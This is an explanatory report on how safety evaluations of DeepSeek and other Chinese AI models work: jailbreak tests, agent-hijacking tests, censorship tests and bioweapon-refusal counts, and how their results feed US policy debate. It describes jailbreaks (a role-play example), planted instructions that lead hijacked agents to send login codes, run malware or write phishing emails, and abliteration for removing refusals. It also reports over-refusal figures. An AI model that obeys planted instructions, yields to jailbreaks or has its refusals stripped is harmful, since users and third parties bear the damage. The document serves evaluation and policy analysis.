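# Safety evaluations of DeepSeek and other Chinese AI models, and their use in the debate over American restraint

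## What do these evaluations measure, and what is the argument about American restraint?

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that developed alongside a hedge fund, released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. R1 is a language model that reasons step by step before it answers, and anyone can download it. Since then, AI developers, security firms, academics and government institutes have tested how R1 and other Chinese models respond to requests for dangerous help. Two results are especially well known. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, said that DeepSeek had no blocks against giving out bioweapons information. The other result comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, which is part of NIST. NIST's September 2025 release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports that DeepSeek's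 most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common form of attack, compared with 8% for American models.

Both sides of the American policy debate over restraint use findings like these. Restraint here means any choice by American developers or lawmakers to slow, delay, test or limit AI for safety when rivals may not do the same.

### January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration, and few people in the West paid attention until American technology shares crashed about a week later. On the day of the crash, Trump told Republican members of Congress that DeepSeek "should be a wake-up call for our industries". Howard Lutnick, his nominee for commerce secretary, told senators that the company had stolen American technology. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, an interview with the investor Kevin Xu, covers both.

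Trump also revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI in his first weeks in office, so the rules for American developers were undecided again just as a strong Chinese rival appeared. Matt Pearl and two colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote in *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* that R1 showed China had nearly closed the gap with American AI companies. They listed governments that had blocked the app or banned it from official devices, including Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea. NASA and the US Navy told their staff not to use it.

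Safety findings came out at the same time. On 28 January the security firm Promptfoo published an analysis based on 1,156 questions. It reported that DeepSeek followed Communist Party restrictions on sensitive subjects and that users could easily get around its other limits. The Washington Times (2025) covered the analysis the next day. The model's weak protections mattered much more to Washington because R1 was close to the best American models and Americans were already using it.

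### How a safeguard test works

Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. They range from refusals trained into the model to filters placed around it.

In an invented example, a bakery chain has trained its chatbot never to reveal the gingerbread recipe. A tester writes 50 requests for the recipe, sends them to the chatbot and passes the replies to a grader, usually another language model following written instructions. The grader finds a recipe in 4 of the 50 replies. The compliance rate, the share of forbidden requests that the model answers, is 4/50, or 8%.

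Next the tester adds a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model answer a request that it would otherwise refuse. This one asks for a play in which a retiring baker dictates the recipe to her apprentice. Now 35 of the 50 replies contain a recipe, and the compliance rate is 70%. Under attack, testers also call this figure the attack success rate. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a widely used set of 510 harmful requests with a standard scoring method, define it as

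$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i$$

where *N* is the number of attempts and *c* is 1 if the grader judges that an attempt worked and 0 if it did not.

The reported success rate of jailbreaks depends on the tester's choices. Suppose a tester tries three jailbreaks on a chatbot, and they succeed 10%, 30% and 70% of the time. The tester could honestly report 70% (the best attack) or 37% (the average). CAISI reports the best attack. For the cyber part of its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a study of a model from another Chinese company, CAISI staff wrote 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, tried 30 public jailbreaks and kept the most effective one for each model. With 30 requests, one changed answer moves the rate by more than three percentage points. The length of reply that a tester allows can also matter. Mazeika and colleagues found that it shifted attack success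 rates by up to 30% under the cruder graders of earlier work.

Scores also depend on which requests a test includes. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's technical paper on the model, reports that R1 without its filter scored 35% for safety on HarmBench, against 83.3% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepSeek attributes the gap to copyright, because R1 will write out song lyrics on request and HarmBench counts that as harm. This explains some of R1's shortfall but can't explain all of it. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench's text requests, so if DeepSeek ran the full text set, they could account for at most 25 of the 65 points R1 lost.

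A compliance rate doesn't measure whether a model's answers are correct or useful. If 15 of the bakery chatbot's 35 recipes get the quantities wrong, its compliance rate is still 70%. If every cookbook prints a similar recipe, the chatbot's users have gained nothing. In safety research, this gain is called uplift, meaning the extra ability to cause harm that a person gets from a model over what they could do without it. Measuring uplift requires a different kind of study, with human subjects. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, ran one in which non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Most tests of Chinese models are not uplift studies. Answers to CAISI's biology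 questions, for instance, are scored on whether the model responds and in how much detail, but not on whether it is right.

A compliance rate of zero under attack is also not a realistic standard. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. AISI found a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of malicious request for every system it tested, but the effort required varied. For biological misuse, experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading system and more than 7 hours to jailbreak another, released six months later.

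### Four things that reports run together

"DeepSeek failed its safety test" can mean at least four things.

A poor result can mean that the model is weak. Capability evaluations test what a model can do, rather than what its safeguards allow it to do for a user. In spring 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on mathematics, science, abstract reasoning, software and cyber tasks. It put the model about 8 months behind the American frontier and reported nothing about refusals. When CAISI later tested the capabilities of GLM-5.2's American rivals, it used versions with the outer filters switched off so that blocked answers would not lower their scores.

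Calling a model unsafe can mean that it answers harmful requests, which is what the gingerbread test measures. On the whole, more capable models aren't better at resisting such requests. AISI compared models' scores on a hard science benchmark with their resistance to attacks in a public competition and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation). DeepSeek's R1 and the older DeepSeek-V3, for example, share the same base model, but R1's extra reasoning training raised the share of problems it solved on a mathematics competition from 39.2% to 79.8%. In the company's jailbreak test, the bare V3 gave unsafe answers 36.4% of the time and the bare R1 85.9%. The academic study *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also reports some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3, and raises the possibility that reasoning training is the cause.

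The third meaning is agent hijacking. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email and a web browser, and an attacker hijacks it by planting instructions in something it will read. The user is the victim here, rather than the attacker as in a refusal test. Agents are vulnerable because the developer's instructions and the contents of a stranger's email reach the model as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them. In a typical test, the tester gives the agent an ordinary task, hides malicious instructions in the data and checks whether the agent follows them.

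American models have this problem too. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports attacks on an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models. The strongest previously known attack worked 11% of the time. After CAISI staff and British testers developed new attacks for that model, the success rate rose to 81%. Repeating attacks also helped. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. A low hijacking score may therefore reflect only a lack of thorough testing.

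The last meaning is political censorship. A 2023 Chinese government directive obliges the country's AI developers to teach their models "core socialist values", and Chinese models often refuse to answer questions about Xi Jinping, Tiananmen Square or Taiwan, or give slanted answers. A refusal counts against the model here but in its favour in a test of dangerous requests, so a model can be heavily censored and also help with malware. In a report on Chinese AI, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, distinguishes the risks posed by any capable model without adequate safeguards from those that come from the political system that produced it, which it considers more serious (CNAS, 2026). The rate at which a model complies with cyber or biology requests is evidence only about the first kind of risk.

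Censorship results also depend heavily on how people ask. The Internet Governance Project's *DeepSeek Says Xi Jinping Is a Dictator* (2025) reports that, without any advanced jailbreak, R1 called Xi a dictator and described camps in Xinjiang.

A model can do well on some of these measures and badly on others, because developers work on each separately. Whether a model counts as "safe" or "unsafe" therefore depends on the measure. For example, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, resisted all the public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried and refused most openly malicious cyber requests. But it answered sensitive biology questions far more often than American models did, and it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software.

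### Open weights, and where the safeguards sit

Many of the best-known Chinese models, including R1 and GLM-5.2, are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters, run them and alter them. Some American models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, are also open-weight, but the leading American models are closed, and users can reach them only through the developer's own service or a cloud partner's.

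Open release lets a hospital or a bank run the model without sending data to the developer, adapt it to its own work and pay only for computing. But the developer gives up control. Every copy includes the model-level safeguards, which are the refusal behaviour trained into the weights. System-level safeguards, the filters, classifiers and account monitoring that a company runs around a model it hosts, are absent when someone else runs the bare weights.

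*DeepSeek-R1* provides an unusually clear comparison of R1 with and without the company's filter. DeepSeek's engineers wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. They attached jailbreaks drawn at random from a collection of 2,232 and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade the replies. The filter checks each user's message against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3 for review and withdraws any reply that V3 classifies as unsafe.

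| R1's unsafe answers | Plain question | With jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Bare weights | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| With DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |

The filter worked better against jailbreaks than against plain questions, presumably because the strange wording of jailbreaks triggered it. It was also blunt, and under attack the filtered system refused 87.3% of requests. The filtered figures deserve some caution because DeepSeek was testing its own product. The figure for the bare weights is damaging, and DeepSeek had no motive to exaggerate it. Protection differed greatly between DeepSeek's website and the downloaded R1 model, so a test result means little without knowing which one was tested. The same applies to censorship, since Xu said in the ChinaTalk interview that more of it happened in DeepSeek's hosted service than in the model itself.

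Trained refusals are not secure in an open model either. A user with access to the weights can cheaply remove the refusals through further training or abliteration, a technique that edits out the model's tendency to refuse. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that once the weights are public, the developer can't fix a flaw or recall the copies. For this reason, CAISI treats its compliance results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse them. A good refusal score shows that the model will turn away a casual user, but it is much weaker evidence that the model will stop a determined one.

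### Three kinds of restraint, two claims

Restraint covers policies with very different costs.

Slowing the training of stronger models is the form of restraint that sacrifices the most, because the developer gives up capability, or at least gets it later, and a rival that keeps going can catch up. How much a developer can slow down before that happens depends on the size of its lead, which capability evaluations measure and safeguard tests do not. CAISI estimated a lag of 8 months for V4 Pro, and AISI put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in cyber skills in mid-2026.

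Testing before release delays a model that already exists. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to state what their safeguards must prevent, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work (preferably with outsiders involved), plan regular retests, and then decide whether all this is good enough. The developer can go on training its next model during this work.

Refusing dangerous requests makes a model somewhat less useful, and how much less depends on how well the developer implements refusal. On DeepSeek's 1,120 questions, without jailbreaks, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave unsafe answers at similar rates, 9.0% and 10.7%. But o1 rejected half of the questions, while Claude rejected only 3.6% and gave safe answers to most of the rest. Refusal is also the only one of the three that a compliance rate measures directly.

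Opponents of American restraint argue that it would give the lead to less careful developers. If American companies slow down or burden themselves with testing, they say, Chinese companies will not, and the world will end up using models with weaker safeguards and built-in Communist Party censorship. They see the Chinese models' poor test results as a reason for America to hurry.

People on the other side conclude from the same results that American safeguards matter more. The strongest models are American, so dangerous abilities tend to appear in them first, and good safeguards on those models can delay when such abilities become cheap and available to everyone. Defenders can use the time gained, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare. There is also a diplomatic argument. Pearl and his CSIS colleagues warned that if Washington neglects safety at home, it will find it harder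 to confront Beijing about irresponsible development.

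## What supports the claim that DeepSeek failed a bioweapons safety test?

Anthropic tested DeepSeek's models on questions about biological weapons. Figures it later gave Congress show that an updated R1 refused far fewer of these questions than Claude did, which is decent evidence of weak safeguards. The figures don't show whether R1 could have helped anyone make a weapon, and Anthropic's executives didn't think it was dangerous in that way.

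### One answer in a podcast

The claim comes from an interview that Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, did with Dario Amodei about two weeks after R1 came out. Lawfare, a national security publication, ran the episode on 5 February 2025 as *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*. Much of the conversation is about export controls on chips, which Amodei had just defended in an essay.

Near the end of the interview, Schneider asked Amodei whether he had anything to say to DeepSeek. Amodei praised its engineers, then described Anthropic's national security evaluations, which check whether a model can produce information about bioweapons that people can't find on Google or easily find in a textbook. According to ChinaTalk's transcript, he said that the DeepSeek model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" and had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever against generating this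 information".

His next remark is much less famous: "I don't think today's models are literally dangerous in this way." He thought they might be later that year or the year after. He advised DeepSeek to take AI safety seriously, and earlier in the interview he had said he would be happy for the company to copy Anthropic's safety methods. (He would have liked its engineers to come and work in America even more.)

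Amodei didn't say which DeepSeek model Anthropic had tested, how many questions the test included, or what scores DeepSeek's and other companies' models received. He also didn't say whether Anthropic had tested DeepSeek's own filtered service or the bare weights, which have much less protection.

Even the meaning of "worst" is unclear. The evaluations he described measure what a model knows, but the failing he reported was that nothing stopped the model from answering, which could also be true of a model that got every question wrong.

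Figures from a different test, run by the technology company Cisco, soon took the place of the missing numbers. TechCrunch's report, *Anthropic CEO says DeepSeek was 'the worst'*, quoted Amodei correctly but also mentioned Cisco's test, in which R1 failed to block a single harmful prompt. Muchai, writing for CryptoPolitan under the same headline, put Cisco's chart of attack success rates into a story about Anthropic's test. A forum commenter presented Cisco's percentages as Anthropic's bioweapons results, then corrected the comment after another reader pointed out the mistake. Cisco took its prompts from HarmBench, which covers many kinds of harm, so R1's 100% attack success rate did not measure bioweapons safety alone. The reader who caught the mistake also noted that DeepSeek's, Meta's and OpenAI's models had all done equally badly on Cisco's chemical and biological prompts.

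### The numbers Anthropic gave later

In a March 2025 submission to the White House on AI policy, Anthropic (2025) said that R1 had answered most questions about biological weaponization, even when the wording made a malicious purpose clear. This is a weaker claim than "absolutely no blocks". Anthropic also acknowledged that DeepSeek showed no direct capabilities relevant to national security.

Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, gave specific refusal counts in June, when he testified to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025) describes a set of 24 expert-level questions about biological weaponization that specialists had rated as concerning. R1-0528, the version of R1 that DeepSeek released in late May, refused 4 of them, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12.

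A gap that large on 24 questions is probably not luck. But DeepSeek released R1-0528 almost four months after the podcast, so these can't be the results Amodei had in mind. Clark gave no count for the original R1 and said only that the R1 models rarely refused.

The two Claude models answered 11 and 12 of the questions, only just meeting the 50% refusal rate that Anthropic expected for content this dangerous. Representative Haley Stevens later told Clark that models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests". In his written reply that September, *Questions for the Record*, Clark (2025) repeated the counts, which show that the Claude models did not refuse consistently. He added that the R1 models had no capabilities that would create "materially new" national security risks.

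Clark argued that tests like these should stay private so that developers can't train their models to pass them. That's reasonable, but it means outsiders can't check whether the 24 questions were a fair sample or how Anthropic decided what counted as a refusal.

*RefusalBench* (2026) offers some outside support. It compares 19 models on identical biology prompts and reports refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. On its leaderboard, R1 refused almost none of the research prompts and roughly 14% of a separate set that any model ought to refuse, close to the 17% that Clark reported for R1-0528. So the finding that R1 rarely refuses looks solid.

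The claim that DeepSeek was the "worst of basically any model" looks less well supported. Llama 3.3, an American open-weight model that Meta released before the podcast, refused even fewer of the prompts in that separate set than DeepSeek did. Across the whole benchmark, the country a model came from did not predict how often it refused.

### Why an answer is not uplift

Refusal counts can't show uplift, which depends on the answers being correct, hard to find elsewhere and usable.

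The evidence on R1's ability in biology is mixed. Anthropic ran several evaluations on designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, and Clark reported total scores of about 17 out of 100 for the original R1 and 22 for the update. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored about 50 and Claude Sonnet 4 over 80. On these numbers, the American models were much more capable of helping with a biological weapon, though R1 was more willing to try. Oddly, the R1 models still beat both human experts and the newest Claude models on the hardest questions from one weaponization test.

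R1 also did well on the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity group SecureBio designed to measure practical knowledge of laboratory work with viruses. Virologists wrote questions about experiments that go wrong and tried to choose ones whose answers aren't online. On the text-only questions, R1 scored 38.6%, while human experts averaged 22.6%.

The scoring is very strict. Each question in the multiple-response format has four to ten statements, and a respondent gets credit only for picking all the correct ones and no others. A virologist who judges five out of six statements correctly gets zero. An expert average of 22.6% therefore doesn't mean that virologists are wrong three-quarters of the time in their own labs. R1's score is good evidence that it had absorbed a lot of specialist knowledge, but much weaker evidence that it could guide a beginner through an experiment. The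 score doesn't show whether R1 refuses dangerous requests, because the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

Ho and Berg (2025), writing for the research group Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, think the virology test is much more informative than the other common benchmarks, some of which resemble a science quiz. They generally consider a low score on such tests reassuring and a high score ambiguous. Written questions don't test whether someone has hands-on laboratory skills or can get into a well-equipped laboratory unnoticed.

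Ho and Berg concluded that the existing evaluations were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make bioweapons. But they thought the evaluations couldn't rule it out either, so they largely agreed with Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. If they were right, the model that most needed safeguards in mid-2025 was an American one that already had them.

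### What trials with people found in 2026

Two trials from 2026 show how much knowledge and practical ability can differ. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. Novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The novices with access still did worse than the models alone, so they weren't getting all the help the models could give.

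In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without language models, on tasks that resemble the steps of a virus genetics project. Their best estimate was that the models made people about 1.4 times as successful, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a small disadvantage to a large benefit. The study used mid-2025 models, and the ones available now are considerably stronger.

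Novices may also be the wrong people to focus on. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (Volz, September 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped several scientists from using its models for research that could have contributed to weapons. The company couldn't tell whether the work was legitimate, so it blocked it as a precaution. Trained scientists need much less help than the novices in these trials, so a smaller uplift could matter. If a scientist ran R1 on a private server, nobody could cut off their access.

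### Are newer Chinese models more dangerous?

Part of Amodei's warning about the future has come true. A former OpenAI researcher who designed some of the first bioweapons evaluations wrote in Lawfare that testers had cleared earlier models because they weren't capable enough to cause extreme harm. The researcher argued that nobody could count on this any longer, and asked what would happen if a "DeepSeek for bioweapons" became widely available.

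The most detailed data on newer Chinese models come from another competitor, the American company Reflection AI. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with twelve other open models, eight of them Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52% on the text-only questions of a revised Virology Capabilities Test, level with Beam. GLM-5.2 led with 56.4%, and the experts scored 21.1%. R1 scored 38.6% on an earlier version of the questions, so the rise isn't an exact measure of progress, but the lead over experts has clearly grown.

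Refusals have not kept up on BioTIER, a SecureBio benchmark with 398 dangerous prompts that a model should refuse for ordinary users and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. Reflection ran all thirteen models on it. Three, including Beam and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, refused more than 60% of the dangerous prompts. The other ten, including all eight Chinese models, refused 35.9% or less. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was also among those ten, so weak refusals aren't limited to Chinese models.

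The pattern is more certain than the exact percentages. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, one of the eight, refused about 95% of the *RefusalBench* research prompts, including 91% of the benign ones. Perhaps the two teams got different results because they reached the model through services with different filters. A few months earlier, SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 models and found that no open-weight model refused even half of the dangerous prompts, while some closed models refused nearly all of them. SecureBio estimated that open models were only about four months behind closed ones in capability, and concluded that the closed models' safeguards offer little practical security while capable, permissive models are free to download.

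Reflection also ran a small trial in which 20 participants with no scientific training each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model. An expert graded the plans against a list of 14 things a workable plan should contain.

| | Kimi K3 | Beam |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who scored zero | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
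| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | 6.6 | 0.4 |

Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't really support that, because it had no group working without a model for comparison. One Kimi user scored 56 and accounted for about 85% of that group's points. Reflection treats this person as an outlier, which makes sense for comparing averages. But biosecurity experts worry about a single capable attacker, and one fairly good plan from ten untrained people is at least a reason to run a much larger trial. Reflection also had an interest in a reassuring answer, since it was about to release Beam's weights publicly.

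Chinese open-weight models now contain considerably more knowledge of virology than R1 did, and most of them still answer most of the dangerous questions on BioTIER. It's still unclear how much this would help someone in a laboratory.

### How far to trust Anthropic

Anthropic competes with DeepSeek. In the podcast, Amodei called DeepSeek a new competitor and suggested that it might now be among the few companies able to train leading models. He was also urging Washington to tighten chip controls, partly because he thought a longer American lead would leave time to make AI safe. The R1 results appear alongside requests for stricter export controls in both the March submission and Clark's testimony.

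OpenAI was also lobbying against DeepSeek at the time. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's submission to the White House stressed Chinese state control and the security of critical infrastructure, while Anthropic's focused on bioweapons. Each company's warning matched the case it was already making about AI, which is a reason to seek evidence from other sources.

But Anthropic knows more about this kind of testing than almost any other company. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers, including DeepSeek, and found that only Anthropic had reported a trial measuring how much its model helped people plan a biological attack. Ho and Berg counted ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and found no sign that DeepSeek had published any.

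Anthropic has also acted on such tests against its own commercial interest. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet citing a TIME investigation, it held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ten days because staff weren't sure whether the model could help terrorists make biological weapons.

Anthropic's expertise doesn't remove its conflict of interest. Ho and Berg warn that developers have a reason to understate the dangers of their own models, and that outsiders mostly have to take the results on trust. A developer testing a rival's model may be tempted to overstate the dangers. Anthropic mostly seems to have avoided this in writing. It told the White House and Congress that R1 posed no new security risk and published counts that were unflattering to Claude, neither of which helped its case for export controls.

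The written counts therefore deserve a fair amount of trust, more than the podcast remark. But Clark didn't want Congress to rely on them. He told Stevens that Anthropic's national security expertise was limited compared with the federal government's, and asked Congress to strengthen CAISI so that it could test foreign models itself.

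## What did the US government's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek find?

CAISI published a test of that kind on 30 September 2025, the same month as Clark's written reply. It was the first comprehensive comparison of DeepSeek with leading American models by a government agency, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were much easier to jailbreak and hijack than the American ones, and more likely to repeat Chinese government narratives. The results are good evidence that DeepSeek's trained refusals were weak, but much weaker evidence that the American models were safe.

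The release that came with the evaluation gives no separate result for biology, so it neither supports nor undermines Amodei's remark about bioweapons.

### CAISI and the AI Action Plan

The Commerce Department formed CAISI in June 2025 by renaming and redirecting the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up in 2023. NIST describes the centre as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research on commercial AI. CAISI therefore has a working relationship with the American industry whose models it compared with DeepSeek's.

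Its instructions to study Chinese models came from the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from a Georgetown University research centre, says the plan's aim was "winning the AI race" and that White House science director Michael Kratsios, AI and crypto adviser David Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote it. The plan itself, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), opens by describing a race for global dominance. A later section covers keeping the government at the forefront of evaluating national security risks in frontier models.

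The plan has no legal force, as the law firm Crowell & Moring pointed out in *White House AI Action Plan Seeks to Establish Dominance, Boost Innovation*. But CAISI is part of the executive branch and didn't need a new law to test models that anyone can download.

According to NIST, the plan directs CAISI to research Chinese frontier models and publish evaluations of them. CAISI must also assess the capabilities of American and "adversary" AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, the state of international competition, and possible security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence. The DeepSeek evaluation follows this list closely, which is why it covers mathematics scores, jailbreaks, political narratives and download counts together. The list does not include assessing whether American models meet a fixed safety standard, and nearly all the headline results are comparisons.

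### Seven models, 19 benchmarks

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models: the original R1 (January), its update R1-0528 (May) and V3.1 (August). It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 and V3.1 were both less than two months old when CAISI published the results.

The evaluation used 19 benchmarks. Thirteen measured performance, and the other six presumably covered security and censorship. Some were public, and CAISI built others privately with universities and other federal agencies. Outsiders can't check the private ones, just as they can't check Anthropic's 24 biology questions.

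Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported that CAISI ran the models from local copies of their weights. CAISI could have done this with DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, but the weights of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4 are not public, so it must have reached those models through a hosted service. The DeepSeek results therefore cover only the safeguards built into the models, not the filter that DeepSeek runs on its own website. They apply to a company that downloads a model and adds no safeguards of its own.

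The evaluation also did not search for spyware, and Hartford stresses in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that CAISI reported no evidence of backdoors or malicious code in the weights. Hartford makes uncensored models and considers the evaluation a political attack, partly because it left out other open models such as Llama. Still, the point about backdoors is a useful correction to some of the alarm online.

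NIST's headline results come from different DeepSeek models. It used V3.1, the most capable of the three, for performance and cost, and R1-0528, the most secure, for hijacking and jailbreaking. This favored DeepSeek, since each result came from its best model in that area. V3.1 was DeepSeek's newest and most capable model, but it was less secure than R1-0528.

The American models used for comparison also vary. NIST compared DeepSeek with the best American model on performance, a cheaper one on cost, and an average of several on security. A hurried reader could easily think that a single American model had won on all three.

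### Hijacked agents

CAISI had explained in January 2025 how it tests for agent hijacking. It started from AgentDojo, an open-source framework from researchers at ETH Zurich, which simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging app Slack and a bank. In each setting, the agent has simulated tools for its work.

CAISI counted an agent as hijacked only if it completed the attacker's malicious task, such as emailing the user's login code to a stranger.

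CAISI thought that the original malicious tasks missed some of the worst risks, so it added three kinds. In one, the agent downloads and runs a program from an untrusted address. In another, it sends all the user's cloud files to an unknown recipient. In the third, it writes a personalised phishing email to everyone the user is due to meet.

The September results seem to come from much the same test. According to NIST, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on login credentials, all in a simulated environment. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow the malicious instructions than those running on American frontier models.

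NIST's release doesn't include the percentages behind that ratio or the number of scenarios, but press accounts of the full report give some of the percentages. Ticong reported that R1 tried to send two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for the American models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reported that V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijack attempts and the leading American model in none. That article is unsigned and contains advice to buyers that isn't in NIST's release, so its figure deserves less confidence.

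An average over several malicious tasks can also hide differences in how often each attack succeeds and how much damage it does. In January, CAISI itself recommended looking at each task separately because both varied widely. Its tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. A model that sends the harmless email half the time could have the same average as one that runs a stranger's program half the time, though the second failure is much more serious.

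The scoring probably also favours DeepSeek. Under the January rule, a weak agent may obey the attacker, fail at the task and be counted as having resisted. V3.1 and the R1 models were generally weaker than the best American models, so if CAISI kept this rule, their hijacking rates may understate how readily they obeyed.

### How "12 times" depends on a small number

The ratio is the hijacking rate of the DeepSeek agent divided by the rate of the American ones:

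$$r = \frac{p_{\text{DeepSeek}}}{p_{\text{US}}}$$

The ratio between DeepSeek's rate and the American rate can change even when DeepSeek's agent is equally easy to hijack. For the login codes, Ticong's figures are 37% for DeepSeek and 4% for the American rate, a ratio of about 9. If the American rate were 3%, the ratio would be about 12, and at 1% it would be 37. If the American rate were zero, as it was for the phishing emails in Daily Security Review's account, there would be no ratio.

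A few test items can therefore change the headline ratio substantially. If CAISI had run 100 attempts on the American models (an assumed number), one fewer hijacked agent would change "9 times" to "12 times". Four hijackings in 100 attempts are compatible with a true rate between about 1.6% and 9.8% (a standard 95% interval). With DeepSeek's rate fixed at 37%, the ratio could then be between about 4 and 24.

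On the same login-code figures, the American agents resisted 96% of the time and DeepSeek's 63%, so the American agents were about 1.5 times as likely to resist. This is the same result as DeepSeek's agents being nine times as likely to be hijacked. The two percentages are much more useful than either ratio to someone deciding whether to let an agent read their email.

The table shows the ratio and the difference for each result with published percentages. The jailbreak figures come from NIST, the phishing figures from Daily Security Review, and the rest from Ticong.

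| Test | DeepSeek | American models | Ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agent writes phishing emails | 48% (V3.1) | 0% (leading model) | none | 48 |
| Hijacked agent sends out login codes | 37% (R1) | 4% | 9 | 33 |
| Answers malicious request under jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% | 12 | 86 |
| Matches Party narratives, English | 5% (V3.1) | 2–3% | about 2 | 2–3 |
| Matches Party narratives, Chinese | 12% (V3.1) | 2–3% | 4–6 | 9–10 |

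The jailbreak result was also a gap of about 12 times, but NIST reported it as two percentages, which showed that DeepSeek's model had answered almost every request. A 12-fold gap in hijacking rates could mean 36% against 3%, which is alarming, or 1.2% against 0.1%, which would worry few people. The published percentages suggest that the actual rates are much closer to the first pair.

A low hijacking rate for an American model also depends on which attacks the tester used. In the January experiment, CAISI's tailored attacks had worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 81% of the time. NIST didn't state in its release whether CAISI developed new attacks for each of the seven models in September. If attacks work on one model 81% of the time, another model can be at most 1.23 times as easy to hijack, because its rate can't exceed 100%. Better attacks would probably have made the ratio much smaller.

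They probably wouldn't have reversed the ranking. When NIST later analysed a public hacking competition, it found that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way around. An attack that hijacks a well-defended American agent would therefore probably also work on a poorly defended DeepSeek one.

### Jailbreaks

Some readers confused the jailbreak test with the hijacking test. FDD's *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025), a brief from a Washington national security research institute, described testers getting DeepSeek's models to comply with malicious user requests, such as to steal passwords or run malware. The models did these things in the hijacking test, where the user had made an innocent request.

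CAISI gave the models openly malicious requests, including ones about phishing and malware, combined with public jailbreaks. NIST reports that R1-0528 responded to 94% of the requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

Ticong instead gives ranges of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek's models and 5 to 12% for the American ones. The American range fits an average of 8%. The DeepSeek range doesn't quite fit, because it starts just above the 94% reported for R1-0528, which NIST calls the most secure of the three. Perhaps Ticong's figures are for particular kinds of request, or use a stricter definition of an answer. Either way, DeepSeek's models answered nearly every request, while the American ones refused about nine in ten.

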